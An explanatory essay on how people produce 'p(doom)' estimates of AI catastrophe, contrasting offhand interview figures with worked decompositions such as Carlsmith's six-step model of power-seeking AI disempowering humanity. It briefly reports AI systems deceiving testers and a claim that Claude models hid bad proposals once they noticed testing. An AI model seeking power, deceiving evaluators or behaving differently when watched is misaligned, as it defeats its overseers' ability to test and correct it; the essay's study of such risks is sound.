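# Offhand and considered estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe

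## What is being estimated, and what separates the two kinds of number

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. Researchers, executives, journalists and professional forecasters have given estimates ranging from 0% to above 99%. Some give a number offhand in an interview, while others define an event, write down their reasons and calculate a probability.

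Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, appeared on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) in August. The presenter, Phil Mattingly, quoted back to him a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity and asked whether he had since become more or less worried. Hinton replied that anybody who estimates probabilities like that is "really just making a wild guess". He said nobody has good evidence because nobody has dealt with anything like this before. He neither repeated nor withdrew the number. He said he was a little less scared because of one idea, that developers might build AI systems that care more about people than about themselves, but he didn't put a number on the change.

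In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate the overall risk.

An offhand estimate, such as Hinton's, is a probability that someone gives in conversation or in a short post without showing how they reached it. Carlsmith's is a considered estimate, which comes with a defined event and stated reasons. Hinton's objection was to anybody estimating such things, so it covers both kinds, and he has a point. Carlsmith's six probabilities are also judgements, and multiplying them does not produce a measurement. But readers can see which of the six they disagree with, and by how much.

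### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community. Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that some of them wanted attention. His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees and the politician Al Gore, so he meant doom of any kind, not AI doom in particular.

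For more than a decade the term stayed an in-joke among rationalists and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, began to warn the public. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against using such numbers, dates the spread to an open letter about the dangers of AI that researchers signed that year. By September 2026 the news site Axios was explaining the term to general readers as shorthand for a "best guess".

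### Event, period and condition

A bare "20%" could answer a dozen different questions. To know which one, a listener needs the event, the period and the condition.

Estimates often refer to one of three events. Extinction is the death of all humans. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future, whether or not people die. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. People also use "doom" more loosely. Scribner explained in the Axios piece *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A collapse from which people recovered after two centuries would count as doom in the loose sense but not as an existential catastrophe.

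Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so nobody can coherently give extinction the higher probability. But extinction could be more or less likely than takeover, because AI systems could take control and keep people alive, and a group of people could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone without any AI system being in charge. One person can give very different probabilities for different events, any of which could be reported as their p(doom). In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on an AI takeover.

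Hinton has attached the same range to different events. According to a transcript at The Singju Post, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will "wipe us out". In another interview, reported by Fortune, he gave 10 to 20% for the chance that they "take over", which he also called a wild guess. If he meant the two probabilities to be equal, a takeover that leaves people alive would have to be exactly as likely as an extinction without a takeover. He may believe that, but more likely the range expresses how alarmed he is, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the figure is 10% or 20%, or whether the event is extinction or takeover. His remarks in October 2026 fit this reading. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him from a Guardian interview as saying that nobody would board a bus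 with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk".

An estimate depends on the period it covers. If the risk of extinction were a constant 1% a year, it would come to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096) and about 52% from 2026 to 2100. Two people who agree completely about the danger could therefore give numbers that differ by a factor of five, if one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the rest of the century.

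Then there is the condition. Many people think of the danger as one that begins with superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people, and they answer as though somebody will certainly build it. Let S stand for the event that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100 and D for doom by the same date. The unconditional probability is

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(not S) × P(D given not S).

Someone might give S a 50% probability, and put the probability of doom at 20% if S happens and roughly zero otherwise. Their unconditional estimate of doom is then 10%. That person can truthfully answer "20%" or "10%", and a reporter who does not ask about the condition cannot tell whether the answer is conditional. Conditions can also concern what people do about the problem, such as whether governments regulate AI or companies carry on as they are.

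Scribner reproduces an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that specifies all three. The experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI (the event) between 2025 and 2030 (the period) if business continues on its current path (the condition). Their estimates ranged from 12.8% for harm through false information to 21.5% for harm through dangerous AI capabilities. The highest estimate isn't comparable to Hinton's, though the numbers are similar, because a catastrophic harm can fall far short of killing everyone.

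### A degree of belief

Even when the question is fully specified, a p(doom) is a different kind of number from most percentages in the news. It is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Cosmos Institute's essay compares it with a figure from John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Graunt's figure was a frequency, the share of cases in which something happened, and anyone could check it against the same records.

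Frequencies need a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. Human extinction by AI has none, and the essay draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to argue that treating probability as personal belief does not solve this problem. A person must still decide what sort of event a one-off event is before giving it a probability. Someone could class AI extinction with new technologies that go wrong, catastrophes that strike a whole species, or unprecedented changes in the nature of intelligence. Each class suggests a different number, and there is no rule for choosing the right class. The essay also argues that nothing could show such a number to be wrong. If someone says 30% and there is no extinction, they had already given that outcome a 70% chance.

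This objection is hard to answer when the estimate is a bare number. It has less force when someone writes down the steps behind the number, because those steps include smaller claims, for example that companies will build systems able to make and follow long-term plans by a certain year. Events can prove some of these claims false well before any catastrophe. The last steps, from a dangerous system to an irreversible disaster, cannot be tested this way.

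The essay also emphasizes how widely the estimates vary, and compares the people giving them to cardiologists who look at the same scans and give one patient anything from a 0.1% to a 99% chance of heart failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cardiologists are all answering one question about one patient, while people who give a p(doom) have often chosen their own event, period and condition. Part of the spread must come from those differences, but nobody can tell how much from the numbers alone.

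### From offhand to considered

Offhand and considered are the two ends of a scale. From the least worked to the most, the main grades are these:

- Assent to an interviewer's number: the interviewer supplies the figure and the speaker accepts it.
- A fresh spoken guess: the speaker comes up with a figure on the spot.
- A stock answer: the speaker repeats a figure from earlier occasions.
- A short written guess: someone posts a figure, with a sentence of explanation at most.
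- A decomposition with reasons: an author splits the event into steps, gives each a conditional probability, argues for it and multiplies.
- A structured group exercise: several people answer one carefully worded question, exchange reasons and revise their answers.

Hinton has given examples of the lower grades. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he said nobody knows how to estimate it, then that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When she read his answer back to him, he said yes. Derbyshire had taken the 10% figure from the public argument over a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic that week. With Bartlett, Hinton supplied the number himself, and his words "I often say" mark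 it as a stock answer. Speakers seldom include such a phrase, so without earlier interviews to compare, a listener usually cannot tell a stock answer from a fresh guess.

The *Newsnight* exchange also shows why an estimate shouldn't be judged by how exact it sounds. Derbyshire specified both the event and the period in her question, which Hinton doesn't usually do when he gives his figure of 10 to 20%. But the precision came entirely from her question, and he answered it with essentially no working.

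Whether an estimate is considered depends on the work behind it and whether anyone else can inspect that work, not on whether it was spoken or written. Bengio told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he had arrived at around 20%. He based this on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two inputs give at least 25%, so he either rounded down or allowed for something else as well. In September 2026 the founder of the website 15.ai, who goes by the name 15, posted on X that the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was below 1%, because humanity will always find ways to intervene. The post gives an event, a period and a reason, but the figure is still a guess. A speaker may have no time to explain the years of work behind a figure, and a long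 document may include a figure that its author typed in a second.

### One's own view, and the view after hearing others

People who have thought hard about the question still disagree, so each must decide how much weight to give the others' views. An independent impression is what a person believes from their own reasoning, before allowing for what others think. An all-things-considered estimate is what they believe after taking those views into account. For example, a researcher's own arguments might lead her to 60%, while colleagues she knows to be just as well informed put the figure near 5%. She may still find her arguments convincing, yet admit that she is unlikely to be the only one who is right. She might then act on something like 20%, though she could sincerely give either 60% or 20% as her estimate.

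Someone deciding how to live or what to fund will want the all-things-considered estimate, but combining many opinions requires independent impressions. People who have already adjusted their estimates toward one another's repeat the same few views, so ten estimates can look like agreement among ten people when most of them borrowed from the same two.

In conversation, people easily mix estimates based on their own reasoning with estimates that take other people's opinions into account. Hinton told Bartlett that his friend Yann LeCun thinks people will always stay in control, that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is sure AI will wipe everyone out, and that both positions seem extreme to him, so the probability must lie somewhere between. He used other people's opinions to set the range before applying his own reasoning about AI. On another occasion, Hinton gave a separate number for each kind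 of estimate, and the two were far apart.

### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing changes of mind. Moves from 1% to 10% and from 41% to 50% both cover nine points, but someone who makes the first now thinks the event ten times as likely, while someone who makes the second thinks it only about 1.2 times as likely. Odds reflect this difference better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

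| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

On this scale, 1% and 10% are 2.40 apart, while 10% and 20%, the ends of Hinton's range, are only 0.81 apart.

The log-odds scale suits the subject because the same evidence should move everyone by the same amount on it. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if doom is coming divided by its probability if doom is not coming. News that is twice as likely if doom is coming should double everyone's odds, which adds 0.69 to their log-odds. In percentages, the same news takes one person from 1% to about 2%, another from 10% to 18% and a third from 50% to 67%. Someone watching only the percentages would think that the third person had overreacted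 or the first had underreacted, even though all three changed their log-odds equally.

Log-odds also stretch out the extremes. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, which Scribner notes, is 9.21 in log-odds. Getting there from 99% takes about as much evidence as getting from 50% to 99%. The investor Marc Andreessen's 0%, which Cosmos Institute's essay cites, can't be placed on the scale because zero has no logarithm, and no evidence could change the mind of someone who truly held that estimate.

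The choice of scale also affects the result of combining views. Suppose the researcher with the 60% impression gives equal weight to her own view and her colleagues' 5%. Averaging the percentages gives 32.5%, while averaging the log-odds (0.41 and −2.94) and converting back gives about 22%.

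## How a number is produced in conversation

People asked for their p(doom) in conversation usually answer within a few seconds. In that time they decide what the question means, turn a feeling about AI into a percentage, round it, and say it to someone who often has a view of their own. Speakers rarely describe these steps, though a few have, on air or afterwards. Psychologists and economists have studied several of the steps using questions about other subjects.

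### Settling what the question means

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about whether AI will end humanity. In 2026 his guest was Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, who said he hadn't read deeply on the subject. In the transcript included in Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, Shapira invites a wild guess that could be off by a factor of ten, then asks for Destiny's p(doom). Destiny asks what doom means. Shapira says definitions vary, but it is roughly the permanent end of humanity's future. Destiny then asks what period the estimate should cover and whether only AI counts, and Shapira lets him interpret the question however he wants.

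So Destiny made up his own question. He put the chance that no humans remain in a hundred years, because of AI or anything else, at less than 1%. He put the chance of a disaster that leaves less than a tenth of humanity alive at less than 5%.

*Doom Debates* is mostly argument, but the p(doom) question is a fixed segment with its own jingle and a trademark sign. Shapira put it separately to two Hollywood producers he interviewed together, and also to the show's own producer. The question specifies neither an event nor a period, and guests can answer without asking for either. Carl Feynman, an engineer with more than four decades in AI, answered "43%" at a conference in 2025. He had earlier described AI systems that compete for resources and squeeze people out over ten years or so, and in the introduction he agreed that humanity's end within the next decade or so looked like his main scenario.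 A listener could take the 43% to cover that decade, the century or the whole future. Shapira's own figure of 50% covers roughly the next 25 years, but he gave the period only when Destiny asked for it.

An interviewer can prevent this by specifying the question, as Victoria Derbyshire did with Geoffrey Hinton on *Newsnight*. But his answer is still hard to compare with his earlier ones. In the same interview he said he used to think the catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed these remarks from Business Insider in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). If his 10% used to cover fifty years and now covers ten, he has become far more worried without changing the number, because a risk of 10% per decade comes to about 41% over fifty years (1 − 0.9⁵).

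### From a feeling to a number

When Shapira asked Destiny why he wouldn't give even 1% for the next ten years, Destiny said he was "literally just kind of vibing it out". He hadn't seen anything that looked like a threat to humanity, and he said a serious hacking event would raise his estimate by 20 or 30 points almost at once. Shapira replied that his own intuitions were just as cheerful, but his 50% came from an argument about what happens once AI systems can outthink the people meant to switch them off.

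Feynman explained his number in a comment under Shapira's transcript of their interview. He had begun with "a very imprecise 50% based on feels". Every few weeks something in the news made him more or less worried, and he moved the number by a few points. It had once been in the 70s and was 41% by the time he wrote the comment. He gave his two latest reasons:

- He went up after a measurement of how often Anthropic's Claude models proposed evil courses of action. The rate had risen gradually over several versions and then dropped to zero. Feynman thought the model had become smart enough to notice when people were testing it, which he said he had predicted in about 2002.
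- He went down after a group of prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence.

Feynman thought these adjustments were easier to defend than the number he started from. The result still depends mostly on that starting number. Going from 50% to 41% is a drop of 0.36 in log-odds. Someone who had started at 10% and reacted just as strongly to the same news would now be at about 7%. The two would still disagree almost as much as they did at the beginning, even though both had followed the news carefully.

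A starting point of 50% is particularly hard to interpret. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin investigated why open-ended questions about probability attract so many answers of exactly 50. Their data suggested that many respondents were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and used it to mean that they didn't know, rather than that the event had an even chance of happening. Fewer people answered 50 when the question came with an explicit scale from 0 to 100%, which podcast guests aren't given.

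People who are unsure can also give answers nearer the middle without saying 50. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber had people value gambles, judge probabilities from samples of coloured balls, and forecast economic variables, and asked them how sure they were of their answers. The less sure people were, the less their answers varied with the true probabilities, so they tended to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. The effect was larger on harder problems. The middle also depended on how the researchers presented the problem, and answers were lower when they divided it into ten possible outcomes instead of two.

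Nobody can measure this drift in a p(doom), because nobody knows the true probability. But if it works the same way there, an unsure person whose reasons support 1% will tend to say something higher, and one whose reasons support 95% will tend to say something lower. The drift would be toward 50% for someone who thinks of two outcomes, doom or no doom. Someone who thinks of ten futures, one of which is extinction, might drift toward a number nearer 10%.

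### Rounding

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari examined answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans over 50 with many questions about the percentage chance of future events, such as living to a certain age. Most answers were multiples of 5, and finer numbers appeared mainly near 0 and 100. They used each person's answers to a set of questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds, and treated each answer as a range. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. If they also use 45 and 55, it probably means something between 47.5 and 52.5.

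Destiny had a similar theory, telling Shapira that people know 0%, 50% and 100%, and that very sophisticated people sometimes know 25% and 75% as well. If he is right, many listeners and many of the people who give such numbers have no real sense of the difference between 2% and 5%. Someone who hears only one interview also can't tell how coarsely the speaker rounds, because they have no other answers to compare.

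Feynman arrived at 43% by making a series of small adjustments to a number he had picked by feel. One reader said the figure reminded them of a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that forecasters who give less-round numbers are more accurate. Feynman replied that in his case "precision does not reflect accuracy".

Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. Rounding 47% to 50% changes the log-odds by only 0.12, but rounding 0.3% up to 1% changes them by 1.21, because it more than triples the stated probability. Rounding 0.3% down to zero is worse, because the speaker then seems to consider the event impossible. Destiny's first answer, "less than 1%", avoids both errors, but it could mean one in 200 or one in a billion.

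### A number from the interviewer

Sometimes the speaker has heard a number before giving one, and that number can pull the estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. In the best-known experiment on anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and what the actual percentage was. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, even though the number on the wheel plainly had no bearing on the question.

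Scott Plous tried a similar method on a question closer to p(doom). In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989), he asked people whether the probability of nuclear war was above or below a given figure, then asked for their own estimate. People given a high figure made higher estimates than people given a low one.

Derbyshire's question on *Newsnight* also contained a figure, the "greater than 10%" that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had posted on X. Besides calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", Hinton said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

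Anchoring may have contributed to that answer, but Hinton had often given 10 to 20% before, so he could have arrived at 10% without Derbyshire suggesting it. Calling an estimate "not unreasonable" is also weaker than making it, and he might have said the same if she had offered 5% or 20%. The only limit he stated himself was that 1% is too low.

Some reports presented this as Hinton's own estimate. In a later article, NDTV wrote that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, although the next sentence quoted him as saying that this didn't seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) included his remark that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. It then listed "Hinton's 10%" with Hubinger's figure, Dario Amodei's 10 to 25% for a civilizational catastrophe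 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It described them all as numbers on the same claim. 凤凰网 credited the original 10% to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had prompted Hubinger's post.

About two weeks after *Newsnight*, Hinton returned to his usual range, giving NDTV 10 to 20%, but for a vaguer event, "catastrophic harm". NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he called the figure more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

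### Adjusting to the audience

An hour into their conversation, Shapira asked Destiny for his probability of AI doom in the next twenty years, and Destiny said he would "up it to five percent". Shapira cheered and said 5% was the lower edge of what he called the sane zone.

The rise is bigger than it sounds because the question had changed. Destiny's first answer, less than 1%, covered extinction from any cause over a hundred years. If the risk were the same each year, that would be less than about 0.2% over twenty years, so 5% is at least 25 times as high, a rise of more than 3.2 in log-odds. But the only reason he gave was that he hadn't yet seen an alarming event, which if anything supports a low number. In his closing statement he said that conceptually he was still pretty much where he had been.

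The arguments may still have persuaded him, since he had agreed with Shapira on most of them. He had also given some of the numbers needed for a higher estimate, though he didn't multiply them on air. Asked about a "warning shot", an AI disaster big enough to frighten people but too small to end humanity, he first wanted to say less than 5%, then settled on 15 to 25% within five to ten years. He was 90% optimistic that people would get AI under control afterwards, partly because, as a human, he felt he had to be. Multiplying 15 to 25% by the remaining 10% gives a 1.5 to 2.5% chance of doom following a warning shot, not counting doom without one.

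Destiny may also have raised his number out of politeness. By the end he knew that Shapira's number was 50%, and Shapira had already asked him why he wasn't giving at least 1%. We can't tell from the transcript how much of the rise was persuasion and how much was courtesy. Another guest, Liam Robins, went from 3% to 8% during his appearance, about 1.0 in log-odds. Shapira's show notes name the Anthropic paper that changed Robins's beliefs about whether AI systems will be aligned by default, so readers can judge whether it justifies the change.

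Other audiences may push numbers down. Shapira complained that people say 2% because it sounds normal, although 2% means odds of 49 to 1 against. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. This is one person's account, and he didn't say what numbers they give in either setting.

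Many speakers may not be trying very hard to be accurate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that people make predictions for many purposes, most commonly small talk, but also to attract attention or build a reputation. He compares small-talk predictions to snack food, and doubts whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

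### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the format of the answer can matter more than everything described so far. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, a comparison group for its 2022 forecasting tournament. The survey first asked for percentages, and the median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

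In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in X in the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and the chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
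|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In log-odds, the gap for AI is about 13.3. Going from 1% to 99% is a change of only 9.2.

The follow-up gave respondents both a different format and examples of very rare events, which could have acted as anchors. The format alone could also have an effect, because people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the answer is seldom far below 1%, and see "1 in a million" used for lotteries. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group the rare examples as percentages, with death by lightning as 0.0003%, and another group the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

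The experiment also does not show that the low answers are right. A median of 1 in 30 million means that a typical respondent considered extinction by AI less likely than a given baby growing up to be president. Few respondents can have had a reason to think so, and probably few had a reason for answering 2%.

The change of format may affect experts less than the public. In a comment on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee writing in a personal capacity said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views, and among its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. When asked for percentages, the experts gave a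 median of 3% for extinction by AI. If the change of format divided their answers by only 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, that 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that there is very little research on whether people forecast accurately at very low probabilities. Events with a one-in-a-billion chance almost never happen, so when one person says 1% and another says one in a million, usually nothing happens and nobody can tell who was right.

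### What a listener can still learn

A spoken number can still convey roughly how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, at least if they have thought about the subject before. Feynman thinks doom is nearly as likely as not, and Hinton thinks it well above 1%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030. These differences are too large to be rounding, though Huang's much shorter period accounts for some of the gap. The change from Feynman's 43% to his later 41% shows only that he had become slightly less worried. When someone is considering the question for the first time, even the rough size of their estimate is doubtful, because the odds experiment suggests that an answer of "2%" may owe more to the percentage format than to any belief about AI.

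Speakers can also give a number to show that they take the risk seriously, which is why Hinton says he gives his. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) quotes him as adding that we don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious. Shapira thinks this is most of what matters, because in his view someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should support similar policies.

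But someone who gives a low number may still be concerned. Just after putting extinction from all causes at less than 1% in a century, Destiny said he would sign the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can also give a high number without feeling much. Destiny suspected that this was true of many people who say AI will probably kill everyone, since they don't act as though they believe it.

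## How a number is worked out

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues for more than forty pages before he explains his probabilities. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The paper covers only the danger from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system could seek power without hating anyone, because almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, computers or influence. If its objective conflicts with what people want, it has a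 reason to acquire these things and to stop people from interfering.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
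| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for building APS systems comes from forecasts that he doesn't discuss in the report, and he invites readers to use their own figure. He gives 80% to there being incentives to build them, because he expects many valuable tasks to need planning and an understanding of the world. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools do those tasks just as well.

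He finds the step about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, harder to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek unintended power in any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet. They can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train it intensively against any power-seeking they can detect. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the system deceives its testers, and he isn't sure how common such deception would be.

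A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond, but he also expects the least careful developers to continue and others to follow to avoid falling behind. If things got that bad, he would be very worried, although humanity could still recover control. He admits he hasn't thought much about the final 95% estimate.

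The 5% covers only catastrophes that follow this path. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the six steps. He leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI and those that AI systems cause without seeking power, so his total for all AI catastrophes would have to be higher.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six probabilities in the report at their 2021 values, so readers can't tell which of his beliefs changed. If he had become certain that people will be able to build APS systems and will want to, the total would nearly double, to 9.9% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), even if he were no more pessimistic about controlling them. If he had instead left those first two probabilities unchanged and raised the ones for the alignment, damage and disempowerment steps to 50%, 81% and 50%, the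 total would be 10.0%.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists their probabilities beside Carlsmith's own, and later additions brought the number of public reviews to twelve. The lowest overall probability was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was above 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These two estimates are 16.6 apart in log-odds, nearly twice the distance between 1% and 99%. Six of the reviewers gave 2% or less.

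Soares used three steps instead of six, giving 85% to the technology arriving in time, 95% to alignment being hard, and 95% to everything after that. Most of the others kept Carlsmith's structure. The table shows six of them, including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and the philosopher of physics David Wallace.

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
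|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

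Lifland agrees with Carlsmith about when the technology will arrive, and none of his other probabilities is more than twice Carlsmith's. But his overall estimate is six times as high, because it is the product of these probabilities, and several of his are moderately higher.

Thorstad's total, 0.00002%, is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two steps account for most of the difference. Thorstad's probability that alignment is hard in Carlsmith's sense is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his probability that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment is 80 times lower. With Carlsmith's figures for those two steps, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%. One reader commenting on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* laughed at Thorstad's total. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, because anyone who divides their belief among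 millions of possibilities must give most of them a tiny share. That is true, but it doesn't help to decide whether AI catastrophe should get a tiny share.

### Other ways to reach a number

An estimate can be worked out in far fewer steps than Carlsmith's. The 20% that Yoshua Bengio gave a reporter rests on two inputs, the chance of human-level AI within a decade and the chance that AI systems or people then turn it against humanity. Their product is higher than 20%, perhaps because he also allowed for the chance that humanity would fight off the attack. With his 50% for the technology, a 60% chance of an attack and a two in three chance that it succeeds would give 20%. The calculation leaves out human-level AI that arrives after the decade, which would raise the long-run total. Bengio's estimate falls somewhere between offhand and considered, because readers can see his two inputs but have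 to guess how he got from their product to 20%.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, took a different approach in a talk, *Will AI end everything?* (2023). She wanted her audience to form their own guess before mixing it with anyone else's, and she was more interested in whether humans lose the long-term future than in whether AI literally kills everyone. Her model follows what she calls cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking. People do about eight billion years of thinking every year, and AI could produce far more. Grace asked what share of the new thinking would go towards bad futures:

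- 28% of it happens in agents, AI systems with goals, and the other 72% in tools.
- Agents spend half of their own thinking on their own goals, and also get control of a fifth of the tools' thinking.
- Half of the agents' goals are bad.

This puts (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5, or about 14%, of AI thinking behind bad goals. An average share doesn't show how often bad goals get more thinking than good ones, so Grace built a second model with a range of values for each quantity. In that model, bad goals got more thinking in 27% of possible worlds. She lowered this to 18%, partly because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way, and partly because humans might keep owning most things even if AI did most of the thinking. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%. She told the audience that she had made the numbers up and might change her mind the next day.

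Liam Robins, the student who went from 3% to 8% on *Doom Debates*, has published two calculations. In 2025 he started from Shapira's list of eleven claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence or that a hostile superintelligence would spare us. Robins estimated how likely each claim was to be true, leaving out one he considered a repeat and one he considered mostly irrelevant. For at least one of these estimates, he wrote that he had "nothing but vibes" to go on. He combined the probabilities in a flowchart and got about 37.5%.

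That seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought doom unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments weren't acting as though they expected doom. The result was 3.38%.

Robins called his discounts Bayes factors, but Bayes factors multiply the odds, and he multiplied the probability. A probability of 37.5% means odds of 0.6. Multiplying those by the combined discount of 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. The discounts also mattered more than the eleven claims did. As a reader pointed out, they limited the answer to 9%, which Robins would have reached only if the flowchart had shown that doom was certain.

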